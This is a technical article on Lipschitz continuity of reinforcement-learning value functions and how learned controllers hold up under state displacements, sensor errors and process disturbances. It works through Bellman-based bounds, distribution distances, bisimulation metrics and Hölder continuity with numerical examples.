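# Lipschitz continuity of value functions and the stability of learned policies under state perturbations

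## Value functions, Lipschitz constants and kinds of state perturbation

In reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, a value function gives the expected total reward from each state. Its Lipschitz constant limits how fast this value can change as the state changes. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) shifted the starting torso angle by no more than 0.0005 degrees in Walker Walk, a simulated task for a two-legged robot, and a trained controller's total reward varied significantly from run to run. A high average score is therefore no evidence that a controller will still score well after a small disturbance. Its robustness depends on the steepness of the value function for some disturbances and on the steepness of the controller's decision rule for others, and a controller can be robust to one kind but not the other.

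### States, policies and values

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a scalar reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns a probability distribution over actions. When the policy chooses every action, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. These dynamics are called the closed-loop system.

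The return is the sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

Two functions describe what a fixed policy will earn. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, set them out for continuous state spaces. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy chooses every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. Each follows from the other:

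$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Substituting the left formula into the right one gives the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Because $V^\pi$ appears on both sides, its steepness at the next states contributes to its steepness at the current state, scaled down by the discount factor.

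The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the largest value that any policy can achieve from $s$, which is the maximum of $Q^*(s,a)$ over the actions. Training rarely ends at an optimal policy, so for a robot already in service the relevant function is usually $V^\pi$, which may be much steeper than $V^*$. Both functions differ from the critic, the neural network that many algorithms train to estimate the value. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) points out that a network with the usual activation functions is Lipschitz continuous in its input. The true value function that it estimates need not be, so a smooth critic proves little about the policy's true value.

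### Lipschitz constants and distances between distributions

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{d_Y\big(f(x),f(y)\big)}{d_X(x,y)}.$$

For $f(x)=3x$, inputs 2 apart give outputs 6 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is $L=3$. If a value function has a Lipschitz constant of 5 units of reward per metre, the values of two positions 2 centimetres apart differ by at most 0.1 units of reward.

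A function with a finite $L$ is Lipschitz continuous. This property is stronger than continuity, but it neither implies differentiability everywhere nor follows from it. The lecture notes *Lipschitz MDPs* give simple examples. The function $|x|$ has constant 1 even though it has a corner at zero. The function $x^2$ is differentiable on the whole real line but has no finite constant there, because it becomes arbitrarily steep as $x$ grows. The function $\sqrt{x}$ is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but has no finite constant, because it becomes infinitely steep near zero. Between 0 and 0.0001, for example, it rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in $x$. Because the constant is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, one steep spot can determine it for the whole function, even if the policy never goes near that spot. A local constant, which holds only within some neighbourhood,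 is therefore often more informative.

Five Lipschitz constants recur in this subject: $L_r$ for the reward, $L_P$ for the transitions, $L_\pi$ for the policy, $L_V$ for the state value and $L_Q$ for the action value. Rewards and values are numbers, so we can compare them by subtraction. Transitions and stochastic policies output probability distributions, so their Lipschitz constants depend on a distance between distributions, for which there are two common choices.

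The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If one action always takes a robot to point A and another always takes it to point B, 2 metres away, the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is 2 metres. If the first action instead leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, and the second leads to each point with probability 0.5, a fifth of the mass must move 2 metres, so the distance is 0.4 metres.

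The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0.2 for the 0.7 and 0.5 pair, and 1 for the two certain outcomes, even if A and B are a millimetre apart. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an environment that adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random and a model that gets the amount slightly wrong. As long as the possible outcomes do not overlap, the total variation distance is 1 however small the error in the amount, whereas the Wasserstein distance equals that error. In a deterministic simulator, nearby states typically lead to nearby but distinct next states, so the transitions would have an infinite Lipschitz constant under total variation.

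When a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $L$ times their Wasserstein distance. In the example, with $L_V=5$ per metre, the expected value of the next state can differ by at most $5\times0.4=2$ between the two actions. The corresponding bound for total variation requires the function to be bounded, but not necessarily smooth. If its values stay between $-M$ and $M$, its averages differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality in its proofs. For a policy that chooses from a discrete list of actions, with every two different actions at distance 1, the two distances are equal.

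A Lipschitz constant depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance between states. Le Lan and colleagues show that any bounded value function is Lipschitz under a metric that puts every two different states at distance 1, while only constant functions are continuous under one that puts all states at distance 0. Engineering practice avoids both extremes, but the choice of units still affects the constant. The state of the simulated walker in Young and Pugeault's experiments combines metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, and a plain Euclidean distance adds them up as if they were all in the same unit. A constant per radian is about 57 times the constant per degree for the same function. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies $L_r$, $L_V$ and $L_Q$ by ten. Rescaling all coordinates by one common factor does not change the constant of a map from states to states,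 like the closed-loop dynamics, because the factor enters both input and output, but rescaling only the velocities can change it. Constants from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same metric, units and reward scale.

### Displaced, misread and disturbed states

Papers on robustness use "state perturbation" for several different events. Consider a wheeled robot that carries parcels along the edge of a loading dock.

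Suppose a passing trolley knocks the robot five centimetres towards the edge. Its sensors report the new position correctly, and the policy runs normally from there. This is a state displacement, a single change to the true state. The change in expected return is exactly the value at the new position minus the value at the old one, so the relevant steepness is that of $V^\pi$. The policy's steepness matters only through its effect on $V^\pi$, which it can make steeper or flatter. For example, a policy that steers sharply away from the edge may be very steep, and that steepness may flatten $V^\pi$ because it lets the robot recover from the knock.

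If the robot stays where it is but its position sensor is wrong by five centimetres, the error is an observation perturbation. The policy picks an action for the wrong position, and the environment applies that action at the true one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised the worst case as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary may replace each observation with any other from a permitted set around the true state. Its example is a car that trusts a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), gives the example of Atari games, where altering the pixels on the screen does not move any object in the game.

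The loss from misreading a state depends on how steeply the policy changes with the state and how steeply the action value changes with the action. The steepness of $V^\pi$ does not enter directly. A robot that takes the same action whatever its sensors report loses no return when they are wrong, even on a dock where five centimetres separate a safe path from a fall. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal with correct observations earns nothing once an adversary swaps the readings, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

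The third case is a process disturbance, a recurring error in the true next state, such as when a sloping floor pushes the robot a few millimetres sideways at every step. Each push acts like a small displacement, so its effect again depends on the steepness of $V^\pi$, but now the discounted losses add up over time. With $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted weights of all the pushes sum to 99, so in the worst case a push of 5 millimetres at every step can reduce the return by as much as the Lipschitz bound allows for a single push of about half a metre.

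Real events can fall into more than one category. A misreading at one step leads to a wrong action, which leaves the robot in a different true state, so the steepness of $V^\pi$ affects the action value. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a mixed case in which the true state changes after the agent chooses its action but before the environment applies it. The agent chose the action for the old state, but the transition starts from the new one, so the change affects the next state as a process disturbance would, even though the transition function is the same.

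*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty robotics and control tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter. Its observation disruptors cover sensor noise and delays. Its environment disruptors cover wind, changes in friction and abrupt outside interventions. Any disruptor can act at every step or once per episode, so the trolley and the sloping floor are both environment disruptions. Its action disruptors cover motors that do not carry out the policy's action exactly. The immediate effect of such an error depends on the steepness of the action value, not of the policy. In another setting, a lasting change to the robot, such as lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, replaces the transition function altogether. Robust MDPs deal with this kind of change by assuming the worst transition probabilities from some set and, as Zhang and colleagues stress,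 they let the agent observe the true state.

### Smoothness in the state and smoothness in the parameters

A reader who searches for "Lipschitz value function" will find many theorems about something else. A learned policy has parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, and one can ask how much the value of a fixed state changes when $\theta$ changes. Döring and colleagues prove a bound of this type: if rewards are bounded by $R_*$ and the gradient of the log-probability of each action with respect to $\theta$ is bounded by $\Pi_*$, then over an infinite horizon

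$$\big|V^{\pi_\theta}(s)-V^{\pi_{\theta'}}(s)\big|\le\frac{\Pi_*R_*}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The same state $s$ appears in both terms on the left. The setting has finitely many states and needs no distance between them, so the theorem does not limit how much values differ between states. In the loading dock example, the value can vary smoothly with the parameters $\theta$ and still drop sharply between nearby states. A position just past the edge has a far lower value than one just short of it under almost any policy, but a small change in $\theta$ may barely affect either value.

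Papers use "Lipschitz" for a value function's smoothness in different variables. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a section headed "Robust Value Function Is Lipschitz" and writes $L_V$ for the constant, but the variable is the policy parameter $\theta$. *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the value function Lipschitz over the set of policies. In *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), a lemma titled "Lipschitz Value Function" concerns states and actions. Wang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by listing smoothness of $V$ in the state, of $Q$ in the action and of the overall objective in $\theta$ as separate statements. Smoothness in $\theta$ is useful for analyzing training, where it limits how much one update can change the return. After training, $\theta$ is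 fixed, and only smoothness in the state matters for a push or a faulty sensor. From here on, "the Lipschitz constant of the value function" means its constant with respect to the state.

### The entropy-regularised objective

Some algorithms reward a policy for staying random as well as for earning reward. They maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

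where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures the randomness of the action choice: it is 0 for a policy that always takes the same one of two actions and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for a fair coin toss between them. The temperature $\alpha$ is the weight of this bonus, and $\alpha=0$ gives back the ordinary objective. The soft value function is the expected return plus the discounted entropy bonuses. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, observe that this is simply the ordinary value of the same policy for a reward that already contains the bonus. With a finite set of actions the best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the optimal soft action value. If two actions differ by 1 in that value, the better one gets a probability of 73 per cent at $\alpha=1$ and more than 99.99 per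 cent at $\alpha=0.1$. The standard algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their soft values. The actor also collects the data from which both learn, as *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) notes. The Walker Walk controller that reacted so strongly to a tiny change in torso angle was a product of SAC, run as a deterministic policy.

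## How the Lipschitz constant of a value function is computed

Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation gives a Lipschitz constant for the value function in terms of the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the closed-loop dynamics.

### One Bellman backup

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the constant $L_r^\pi$ bounds how fast the expected immediate reward $r_\pi(s)$ changes with the state. The closed-loop constant $L_P^\pi$ bounds the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions from two states, relative to the distance between those states.

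Let $V_0=0$ and apply the Bellman equation again and again:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_n(s')\big],$$

so that $V_n$ is the expected return over the next $n$ steps. Suppose $V_n$ has Lipschitz constant $L_n$, and compare two states a distance $d$ apart. Their immediate rewards differ by at most $L_r^\pi d$. Their next-state distributions are at most $L_P^\pi d$ apart, so the averages of $V_n$ under them differ by at most $L_nL_P^\pi d$, which the discount factor then shrinks. Adding the two parts gives

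$$L_{n+1}=L_r^\pi+\gamma L_P^\pi L_n .$$

With $q=\gamma L_P^\pi$, this recursion produces $L_n=L_r^\pi(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{n-1})$. The term $q^i$ belongs to the reward $i$ steps ahead: by then the displacement may have grown by the factor $L_P^\pi$ a total of $i$ times, and discounting has reduced the reward's weight by $\gamma^i$. If $q<1$ the sum converges, and

$$L_V\le\frac{L_r^\pi}{1-\gamma L_P^\pi}.$$

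The bound also holds for $V^\pi$, because the functions $V_n$ converge to it and a limit of functions that satisfy the same Lipschitz bound satisfies it too. If $q\ge1$ and the reward varies at all, $L_n$ grows without limit and the recursion gives no Lipschitz bound for $V^\pi$.

In a one-dimensional example, the state is a number $s$, the next state is $s'=1.2s+a$, the reward is $-|s|$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Without control, the state moves 20 per cent further from zero at every step. Under the policy $a=-0.7s$, the next state is $s'=0.5s$, so $L_r^\pi=1$ and $L_P^\pi=0.5$. The constants $L_n$ are 1, 1.45, 1.65, 1.74 and so on, approaching $1/(1-0.45)\approx1.82$. This bound is exact because the value function is $V^\pi(s)=-|s|/(1-0.45)$.

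*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a paper on learned state representations, states this closed-loop bound and applies it to both $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$. The constant can be too small for $Q^\pi$ because the action value holds the first action fixed, so the policy cannot correct the displacement on that step. In the example, the steepness of $Q^\pi$ in the state is $1+0.9\times1.2\times1.82\approx2.96$. The constant is still too small at $\gamma=0.8$, where the example meets the paper's condition on the transitions.

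### Separate constants for the policy and the environment

Computing the closed-loop constant requires knowing how the policy and the environment act together, but often only their separate constants are available. For this case, most later work cites a theorem that Rachelson and Lagoudakis proved in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (2010). They define the distance between two state-action pairs as the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. They then assume that rewards change by at most $L_r$ times this distance, and next-state distributions by at most $L_P$ times it.

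Moving the state by $d$ then affects the value in two ways. It changes $Q^\pi$ directly, by up to $L_Qd$, and it changes the chosen action by up to $L_\pi d$, which alters $Q^\pi$ by up to another $L_QL_\pi d$. Hence $L_V\le L_Q(1+L_\pi)$. Putting this into the Bellman backup gives the recursion $L_{Q,n+1}=L_r+\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)L_{Q,n}$, and if $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1$ it converges to

$$L_Q=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)}.$$

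The theorem also covers stochastic policies, with $L_\pi$ measured in Wasserstein distance. Rachelson and Lagoudakis wanted it so they could find how far from a state its best action remains the best. Five years earlier, Hinderer's *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes* (2005) had set out general tools for such proofs. The lecture notes *Lipschitz MDPs* credit both works.

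A single $L_P$ for states and actions together is wasteful when one of them matters much more than the other. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, keep them apart. Let $L_r^s$ and $L_P^s$ be the constants with respect to the state, and $L_r^a$ and $L_P^a$ those with respect to the action. Their proof compares two states in two stages. Changing the state while keeping the same distribution over actions contributes $L_r^s+\gamma L_P^sL$ to the constant. Changing the action distribution while keeping the state contributes $L_\pi(L_r^a+\gamma L_P^aL)$. Solving for $L$ gives

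$$L_V\le\frac{L_r^s+L_r^aL_\pi}{1-\gamma L_P^s-\gamma L_P^aL_\pi}.$$

The bound holds only if its denominator is positive, which requires $\gamma(L_P^s + L_P^a L_\pi) < 1$. When the state and action constants are equal, the bound reduces to the one from 2010.

The 2026 criterion improves most on the 2010 one when actions have a weak effect. For $s'=0.9s+0.1a$ with the policy $a=-0.7s$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the 2010 criterion is $0.9\times0.9\times1.7\approx1.38$ and fails. The 2026 criterion is $0.9\times(0.9+0.07)\approx0.87$ and holds. The newer bound also does not depend on the units of the action. Expressing motor torques in smaller units raises $L_\pi$ and lowers $L_P^a$ by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged but can change $L_P(1+L_\pi)$.

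### Why a steeper policy can flatten the value function

The running example meets neither criterion. Its constants are $L_P^s=1.2$, $L_P^a=1$ and $L_\pi=0.7$, so the 2010 criterion comes to $0.9\times1.2\times1.7\approx1.84$ and the 2026 criterion to $0.9\times1.9=1.71$. Yet the true value function has a Lipschitz constant of only 1.82.

The failure comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the effect of the state, 1.2, to the effect of the policy's reaction, 0.7, as if both acted in the same direction. The reaction opposes the displacement, so the closed-loop constant is $1.2-0.7=0.5$. A Lipschitz constant has no sign, so a bound built from $L_\pi$ cannot distinguish a policy that corrects a displacement from one that amplifies it.

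Varying the strength of the correction shows how misleading this can be:

| Policy | Next state | γ × closed-loop constant | 2026 criterion | True constant of $V^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | $1.2s$ | 1.08 | 1.08 | none: the value is $-\infty$ unless $s=0$ |
| $a=-0.1s$ | $1.1s$ | 0.99 | 1.17 | 100 |
| $a=-0.2s$ | $s$ | 0.90 | 1.26 | 10 |
| $a=-0.7s$ | $0.5s$ | 0.45 | 1.71 | 1.82 |
| $a=-1.2s$ | $0$ | 0 | 2.16 | 1 |
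| $a=-2s$ | $-0.8s$ | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.57 |

The flattest policy, $a=0$, comes closest to meeting the criterion but is the only one in the table without a finite value. Each steeper policy up to $a=-1.2s$ makes the value function flatter. Policies steeper than that overshoot, and the value function becomes steeper again. A penalty on $L_\pi$ during training can therefore make $V^\pi$ steeper if it weakens the corrections that keep the system stable.

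Failing a criterion removes the guarantee, but the action-value function may still be Lipschitz, as Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out. They add that an upper bound obtained directly from the action-value function is as good as their theoretical one and probably better in practice. Gelada and colleagues note that the condition is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time. The constant is then finite, though it may be very large. With $a=0$, it is about 14 after 10 steps, 570 after 50 and 27,000 after 100.

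Even the closed-loop condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it bounds only one step at a time. Suppose a policy produces the dynamics $x'=0.5x+2v$ and $v'=0.5v$ for a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, with reward $-|x|$. A displacement in velocity more than doubles in the first step, and the closed-loop constant is 2.12, so $\gamma L_P^\pi\approx1.91$ and the condition fails. Every displacement eventually dies out, however, and summing the discounted rewards gives a true Lipschitz constant of about 6.2 for the value function. Measuring velocity in units twenty times smaller leaves the physical system unchanged but lowers the closed-loop constant to 0.55, so the condition holds.

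Sometimes no such repair is possible, because nearby trajectories actually separate faster than discounting shrinks their effect. The value function may then satisfy only Hölder continuity, a weaker property, as *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows.

### The optimal value function

The constant of the optimal value $V^*$ does not involve $L_\pi$ at all. Suppose $Q^*$ changes by at most $L_Qd$ when the state moves by $d$ and the action stays the same. Let $a_1$ be the best action in state $s_1$. An agent displaced to $s_2$ can still take $a_1$, and its best action is at least as good, so

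$$V^*(s_2)\ge Q^*(s_2,a_1)\ge Q^*(s_1,a_1)-L_Qd=V^*(s_1)-L_Qd.$$

Swapping the two states gives the same inequality in the other direction. Taking the maximum over actions therefore does not amplify differences, and the recursion becomes $L_{n+1}=L_r+\gamma L_PL_n$, where $L_r$ and $L_P$ now measure only changes in the state. If $\gamma L_P<1$,

$$L_{V^*}\le\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P}.$$

Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a proof, which they need to turn errors in a learned model's predictions into errors in its action values. They start the recursion from any Lipschitz function instead of zero, and the limit is the same because each step multiplies the starting constant by $\gamma L_P$.

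An optimal policy may jump from one action to another between neighbouring states. A robot facing a pillar might pass it on the left from one position and on the right from a position a millimetre away. This jump does not make $V^*$ discontinuous, because both actions are equally good at the switching point. A suboptimal policy can switch where one action is much worse than the other, and then $V^\pi$ jumps as well. *Numerical Approximations for Average Cost Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture slides by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2014), notes that under their assumptions the optimal discounted cost is continuous in the state, while the cost of a fixed policy might not be.

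This bound can also be loose, because it allows for the worst action at every step, which an optimal agent does not take. In the running example, $\gamma L_P=1.08$, so the condition fails. But the policy $a=-1.2s$ brings the state to zero in one step, so $V^*(s)=-|s|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. At $\gamma=0.8$, the condition holds and the formula gives 25, but the true constant is still 1.

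*Lipschitz MDPs* works through a stock-control problem in which a shop pays 1 for each unit it orders, 2 per step for each unit in storage and 5 per step for each unit of unmet demand. Changing the stock level by one unit changes the next level by one unit, so $L_P=1$. The notes use $L_r=1+5=6$, which gives a bound of 60 when $\gamma=0.9$. The ordering cost depends only on the action, so the argument above allows $L_r=5$ and a bound of 50. The actual constant is 20. At very high stock levels, one more unit costs 2 per step for a very long time, for a total of nearly 20. At low levels, a missing unit costs only 1 because the shop can order a replacement at once. If the shop could never reorder, it would need the bound of 50.

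### Which actions are available

The argument for $V^*$ works only if the action that the displaced agent copies is still available to it. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that if the set of available actions changes abruptly between two nearby states, continuous action values do not guarantee a continuous state value. For example, if a robot can recharge only on a marked pad, the state value can jump at the edge of the pad even though the floor and the robot's motion are the same on both sides.

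Theorems that allow the action set to vary therefore require it to vary gradually. Hinderer measures the change with the Hausdorff metric, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau assume that this distance is at most a constant $L_A$ times the distance between the states. In their example, a warehouse with capacity $M$ and stock $x$ can order any amount from 0 to $M-x$. One more unit in stock lowers the largest possible order by one, so $L_A=1$.

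With such a constant, a displaced agent can choose an allowed action within $L_Ad$ of the one it would have copied. Repeating the proof with this action gives the formula of Dann and colleagues, with $L_A$ in place of $L_\pi$. If every state allows the same actions, $L_A=0$ and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

### Other ways of measuring distance

All these bounds use the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions. Under total variation the condition $\gamma L_P<1$ disappears. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the expected next value can differ by at most this range times the total variation distance. The bound becomes

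$$L_V\le L_r^\pi+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,L_{TV}^\pi,$$

where $L_{TV}^\pi$ is the closed-loop constant under total variation. The size of the value function has replaced its steepness on the right-hand side, so there is no recursion to diverge.

This approach requires a stronger assumption, which deterministic dynamics usually violate but random noise can satisfy. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the running example under the policy $a=0$, and cut the reward off at $-1$ to keep it bounded. Then $L_{TV}^\pi\approx4.8$ and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 44, although the Wasserstein criterion still fails, at 1.08.

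*Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) proves both kinds of bound for undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps. Under total variation, the Lipschitz constant of the optimal action value grows in proportion to $H$. Under the Wasserstein distance, it is $L_r$ times a sum of powers of $L_P$, which grows exponentially with $H$ when $L_P$ exceeds 1. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise obtains a bound without the denominator $1-\gamma L_P$, for a value function that already allows for model errors. This bound also depends on the size of the value.

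Another option is to change the distance between the states themselves. Gelada and colleagues train a neural network $\phi$ to turn each observation, such as an Atari screen of 33,600 pixel values, into a point in a much smaller latent space. The training minimises the errors in predicting the reward and the next latent point, and techniques from generative adversarial networks keep the latent model's Lipschitz constants small. If a policy that acts on latent points has a value function with constant $K$ in the latent model, its true action values satisfy

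$$\big|Q^\pi(s_1,a)-Q^\pi(s_2,a)\big|\le K\,d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+\frac{2(\varepsilon_r+\gamma K\varepsilon_P)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next latent distribution.

The last term can dominate: with $K=5$, $\gamma=0.99$ and both errors equal to 0.01, it is 11.9 even for two states at the same latent point. The bound also depends on latent distance rather than physical distance. If $\phi$ is steep, a push of a few centimetres can move the latent point a long way, so a small $K$ does not by itself make a robot robust to pushes.

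Bisimulation metrics go further and define the distance between states by their consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to groups of states that are again bisimilar. Gelada and colleagues give the example of two screens of the game Asteroids that differ only in the colours of the asteroids. The metric of Ferns and colleagues, which they use, turns this all-or-nothing relation into a distance, the unique solution of

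$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance computed with $d$ itself. The equation has the same form as the Bellman backup for a difference in values, and as a result

$$|V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_2)|\le\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The optimal value is thus Lipschitz by construction, with no condition on $L_P$. Two states that the agent can never leave, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0, show that the constant cannot be smaller. At $\gamma=0.9$ the equation gives $d=0.1+0.9d$, so $d=1$. The values are 10 and 0, so they differ by 10 times the distance.

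The value function changes gradually with bisimulation distance, but that distance can change sharply with physical position. On the loading dock, a position just short of the edge and one just past it are millimetres apart on the floor but far apart in the bisimulation metric. Bounding the loss from a physical push therefore still requires knowing how quickly bisimulation distance grows with physical distance. The inequality also doesn't hold for every fixed policy, because the metric compares two states under the same action, while a policy may choose different actions in bisimilar states. For example, an Asteroids player that shoots only at red asteroids can earn very different returns from two bisimilar screens whose asteroids differ in colour.

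## When the value function is not Lipschitz

The geometric sum for the Lipschitz constant diverges when a displacement grows faster than discounting shrinks its weight. The value function can still be continuous in that case if the state space is bounded, because the distance between two trajectories cannot exceed the diameter of the space. The degree of continuity depends on how fast trajectories separate relative to how fast discounting reduces the weight of later rewards.

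### Separation against discounting

The discounted difference in reward between two trajectories can grow by a factor of up to $\gamma L$ per step, where $L$ is the closed-loop constant $L_P^\pi$. It therefore shrinks to zero if $L<1/\gamma$ and may keep growing if $L>1/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is about 1.01, so the distance between trajectories only has to grow by slightly more than 1 per cent per step to exceed the effect of discounting. At $\gamma=0.8$ it has to grow by more than 25 per cent per step.

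*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, by Harder and Peitz, analyzes the value function of a fixed policy on both sides of the threshold. The paper assumes a state space of finite diameter $D$ and a Lipschitz reward. It allows random dynamics as long as two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart are, on average, at most $L^td$ apart after $t$ steps. The result uses Hölder continuity. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent $\beta$, between 0 and 1, if its values at points a distance $d$ apart differ by at most a constant times $d^\beta$. Lipschitz continuity is the case $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.5$, a displacement 100 times smaller gives a bound only 10 times smaller.

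| Closed-loop constant | Hölder exponent | Largest difference in value at distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L<1/\gamma$ | 1 | $\dfrac{L_r}{1-\gamma L}\,d$ |
| $L=1/\gamma$ | any $\beta<1$ | $\dfrac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\,d\,\big(\ln(D/d)+1\big)$ |
| $L>1/\gamma$ | $\beta=\dfrac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}$ | $\dfrac{L_r\ln L}{(1-\gamma)\ln(\gamma L)}\,D^{1-\beta}d^{\,\beta}$ |

The proof splits time at the step $T$ where the bound on the separation reaches the size of the state space. Setting $L^Td=D$ gives

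$$T=\frac{\ln(D/d)}{\ln L}.$$

The proof bounds the separation by $L^td$ before $T$ and by $D$ after it. If $\gamma L>1$, the weighted differences grow up to step $T$ and shrink afterwards, so the terms around $T$ dominate the sum. They are of size $L_r\gamma^TD$, and substituting $T$ gives $\gamma^T=(d/D)^\beta$ with the exponent in the table. With a smaller displacement, the trajectories take longer to separate fully, and discounting reduces the effect of these later differences. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of $1/d$, so the protection is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If $\gamma L=1$, every step up to $T$ contributes the same amount, and the number of these steps produces the logarithm in the second row.

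Harder and Peitz also show that no tighter bound holds for all systems with the same $L$, $\gamma$, $D$ and reward constant. In continuous time, they use a system whose state grows at the rate $L$ until it stops at the end of the interval $[0,D]$. With a reward proportional to the state, the largest difference in value between states at each distance equals the bound exactly. In discrete time, they test the map $x\mapsto x^{L}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $L=1.5$ and discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and the true differences come close to the bound. A particular system may still have a much smoother value function.

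### An unstable balance point

In the previous section, the uncontrolled system $s'=1.2s$ had infinite cost from every state except zero. If walls at $-1$ and 1 stop the state and the cost per step is $|s|$, the largest possible total cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is a special case of an example in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023).

A state that starts at exactly zero stays there, and its cost is zero. A state that starts at 0.0001 grows by 20 per cent per step and reaches the wall after 51 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted cost is about 3.5 before it reaches the wall and 59.9 from then on. Shifting the initial state by 0.0001 therefore raises the total cost from zero to about 63, out of a possible 100.

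| Displacement from 0 | Added cost, $\gamma=0.8$ (at most 5) | Added cost, $\gamma=0.9$ (at most 10) | Added cost, $\gamma=0.99$ (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 82 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.11 | 63 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000025 | 0.00054 | 38 |

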